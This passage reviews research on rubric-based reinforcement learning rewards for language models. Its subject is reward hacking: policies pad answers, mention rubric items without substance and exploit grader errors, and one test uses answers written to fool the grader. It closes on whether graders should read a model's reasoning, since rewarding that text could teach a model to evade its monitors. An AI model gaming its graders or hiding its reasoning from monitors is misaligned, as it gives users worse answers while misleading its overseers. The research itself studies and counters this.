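Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 cases of false credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, such as a summary that gave the date when the criterion required the date and the duration. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, such as inferring that nobody was hurt from "the crew went back to work". In the other 29%, the answer only loosely matched the criterion, such as "a faulty pump" for "a worn pump seal". GPT-4o-mini gave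 about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both.

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a warning sign that needs only the policy's own probabilities, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. A program then calculates how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

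$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big(\log p_{\text{without rubric}} - \log p_{\text{with rubric}}\big)\;\text{per token}$$

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop early. However, the gap measures progress toward the rubric, so developers can't use it to detect an incomplete rubric.

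### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for gaps in the rubric by having the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

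The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Inclusion criteria are easier to write. A rubric for the incident report can list the date, the duration and the maintenance team, but nobody can list every false detail that a policy might add.

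Overall quality fell less with a better grader, but it still fell. In medicine, it dropped by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

This evidence is limited because each setting had one training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy on rubrics with more criteria about errors, which would test their explanation directly. The trained policies also wrote much longer answers. A longer answer usually contains more false claims even if their share stays the same, so part of the decline could reflect length.

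In medical experiments, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on a weighted sum of criteria cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. To test the effect of length separately, the paper halved the maximum length, which made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. The paper attributes much of the drop to the weighted sum.

### When easy criteria pay for a wrong date

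Suppose a rubric for the incident report gives three points for the correct date, two for naming Line 2, and two for stating that nobody was hurt. Suppose also that the grader makes no mistakes.

| Summary | Criteria met | Weighted sum | All must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coolant leak on 14 March stopped production. | Date | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0 |
| A leak on 17 March stopped Line 2. Nobody was hurt. | Line, injuries | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0 |
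| A leak on 14 March stopped Line 2. Nobody was hurt. | All three | 1 | 1 |

If a GRPO group contains only the top two summaries, the weighted sum gives the summary with the right date an advantage of −0.07 and the summary with the wrong date an advantage of +0.07. Training then favors the summary with the wrong date, even though the date has the highest weight and every label is correct. If the reward instead requires all three criteria to hold, both summaries get zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the group also includes the complete summary, that summary gets an advantage of +0.67 and the other two get −0.33 each.

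Raising the date's weight to five points would fix this small example, but medical rubrics often have about 30 criteria, so many small successes can still outweigh one serious failure. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changing the weights left appropriateness at 25.3.

More fundamentally, a weighted sum ignores how hard each criterion is to meet. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care can add as much reward as a reminder to drink water, which a language model can produce with almost no training. In one example, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replies with about 10,900 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text. When the researchers retrained the model, its appropriateness score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50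 steps.

The incentive to exploit the reward is visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward. The table compares these changes, in points, under the weighted sum, under groups of the original criteria that must all hold, and under the paper's full method, ProRubric, which also rewrites each group as one broader requirement with a failure clause.

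| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Verbatim groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, omitting the most important advice lowered the reward by no more than this noise. An answer could omit that advice, mention one more item and get a higher reward.

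ProRubric sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation: ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what to do next. On the four-billion-parameter model, this raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum. An eight-billion-parameter model reached 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

The smaller model still ended far below its starting point. The groups' scores are added together, so the policy can make up for a failed group with a successful one, and extra material can still raise the total. The model's answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to about 9,800. The edits support this explanation, since under ProRubric, naming one item adds exactly as much to the score as deleting the key advice removes.

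Grouping criteria may also make grading harder. ProRubric's grader returns one verdict for each group of requirements, and criteria with several parts were the largest source of false credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Grouping could therefore reduce compensation but produce more wrong labels.

Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much as adding real content in medicine, but nothing measurable in science or writing. A science criterion might require deriving a particular energy threshold, which a policy can't do just by mentioning the topic. The gain in writing remains unexplained.

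*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents these results as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because changing how the criteria were combined improved appropriateness even though their wording stayed the same. But those changes recovered only 9 to 11 of the 28 points lost in medicine, so incomplete rubrics could also account for much of the rest.

### Dropping criteria at random

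*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same rubric but ignores a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, so their rewards remain comparable. This is meant to stop a policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, because that criterion often doesn't count.

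This explanation is incomplete, because dropout removes good criteria as often as exploitable ones. Suppose a rollout is u points ahead of its group's average, and criterion k contributes a_k of those points. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the lead u′ that remains has

$$\mathbb{E}[u'] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u'] = f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Dropout shrinks every rollout's average lead by the same factor, and GRPO largely cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. But dropout adds more noise to a lead that comes from one heavy criterion than to an equal lead spread over several lighter ones. With f = 0.5, a five-point lead from one criterion becomes 2.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A five-point lead from five one-point criteria has the same average but a standard deviation of only 1.1. Dropout should therefore slow the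 learning of anything that depends on one heavy criterion, which includes many tricks but also getting the date right when a wrong date loses five points. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout but did not test it, and they treat the argument as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

To measure hacking, two judges graded the policy's answers every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. One was GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training rewards, and the other was the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, Claude's score for the eight-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini were simply too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

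The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600. The gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's, in percentage points.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, Claude's score | Medicine, gap | Science, Claude's score | Science, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Most of the gap remains. The higher dropout rate removed about a fifth of it in science and a twentieth in medicine.

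Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. Without dropout, the science policy's best score was 67.5%, ten points above the late-training average for policies trained with dropout. The best scores with dropout were only slightly higher, at 69.8% in science and 31.5% in medicine. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which makes it too expensive to grade every rollout, but occasional checks with Claude are enough to find the peak. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't make these checks or has to keep training for other reasons.

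The medical gains could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained the four-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, while the policy without dropout averaged 23.2%.

A refinement called *Block Dropout* groups criteria that repeat each other and drops each group as a whole. If three criteria all require a clear structure and the program drops each independently with a probability of 50%, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes it 50% of the time. Block Dropout raised the larger policy's score by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science compared with ordinary dropout.

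### Checking more of the labels with a program

Dropout leaves the grader's mistakes in place. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, try to prevent them. Their policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answers questions about images, and their method treats each criterion in one of two ways:

- If a program can check the criterion, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, because it might report that value even when the answer doesn't contain it.
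- Otherwise, a language model judges the criterion from the answer and a written reference. It never sees the image, from which it might work out the solution itself and credit the policy for it.

The scoring function also gives zero reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, no matter how well it does on the others.

Yu and colleagues tested the grader on 1,000 answers designed to deserve no credit. The table shows how often it gave them credit in the three most difficult categories.

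| Grader | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No check by a program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown these differences. The improvements are modest, and 18% of the hostile answers still received credit.

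These figures aren't comparable with the gaps in the dropout experiments, because Yang and colleagues followed a policy as it adapted to its grader, while Yu and colleagues tested a grader on a fixed set of bad answers. A policy that trains against the improved grader for long enough may find weaknesses that the fixed set doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues did track their policies on 15 image benchmarks, where the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training on the final answer alone. But those gains also depend on the extra criteria and the new scoring function, so they don't show how much the better labels contributed.

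The two methods could be combined, because one improves the labels and the other varies which of them count. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, on the grounds that methods like dropout leave those defects in place. Another option is to train the critic alongside the policy, as RLAC does, so that the policy never trains against a fixed critic.

### Are scalar reward models easier to exploit?

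Many researchers expect structured rewards to be harder to exploit than a single learned score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes much reward hacking to compressing complex goals into one number, and claims that rubrics and other detailed signals narrow the loopholes. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that a single score can hide which criterion decided a judgment and can worsen over-optimization.

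Testing these arguments requires training the same policy on the same prompts with the same algorithm, once with a scalar reward model and once with structured labels, and tracking the quality of both runs with an independent judge. None of the experiments in this section does that. Yang and colleagues point out that the quality of their rubric-trained policies rose and then fell, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented for scalar reward models in 2023. Rubrics therefore don't prevent the problem, but the models and tasks were too different to show which kind of reward is worse.

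In the closest controlled test, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* held the policy, prompts, criteria and algorithm constant and found that one overall score from the judge worked better than a weighted sum of separate labels. But that judge read the whole rubric before scoring, so it was not a scalar reward model trained on human comparisons.

Some earlier comparisons that appear to favor structure measured performance rather than exploitation. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics improved results on HealthBench, but HealthBench itself scores answers with case-specific rubrics, and such scores can rise while the answers get worse. RLAC also beat a scalar reward model, but its validator could consult Wikipedia.

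Structured labels do make hacking easier to diagnose, since they let Mahmoud and colleagues list the exact criteria that their grader had wrongly credited.

### Should graders read the policy's reasoning?

Many policies write out their reasoning before they answer. A critic that read this text could find a mistake such as "6 × 40 = 260" even when the answer contains only the final cost. However, rewarding the reasoning text can make it less informative to the people who oversee the model.

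In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade the systems that monitor it. A critic can still check any working the policy includes in its answer.
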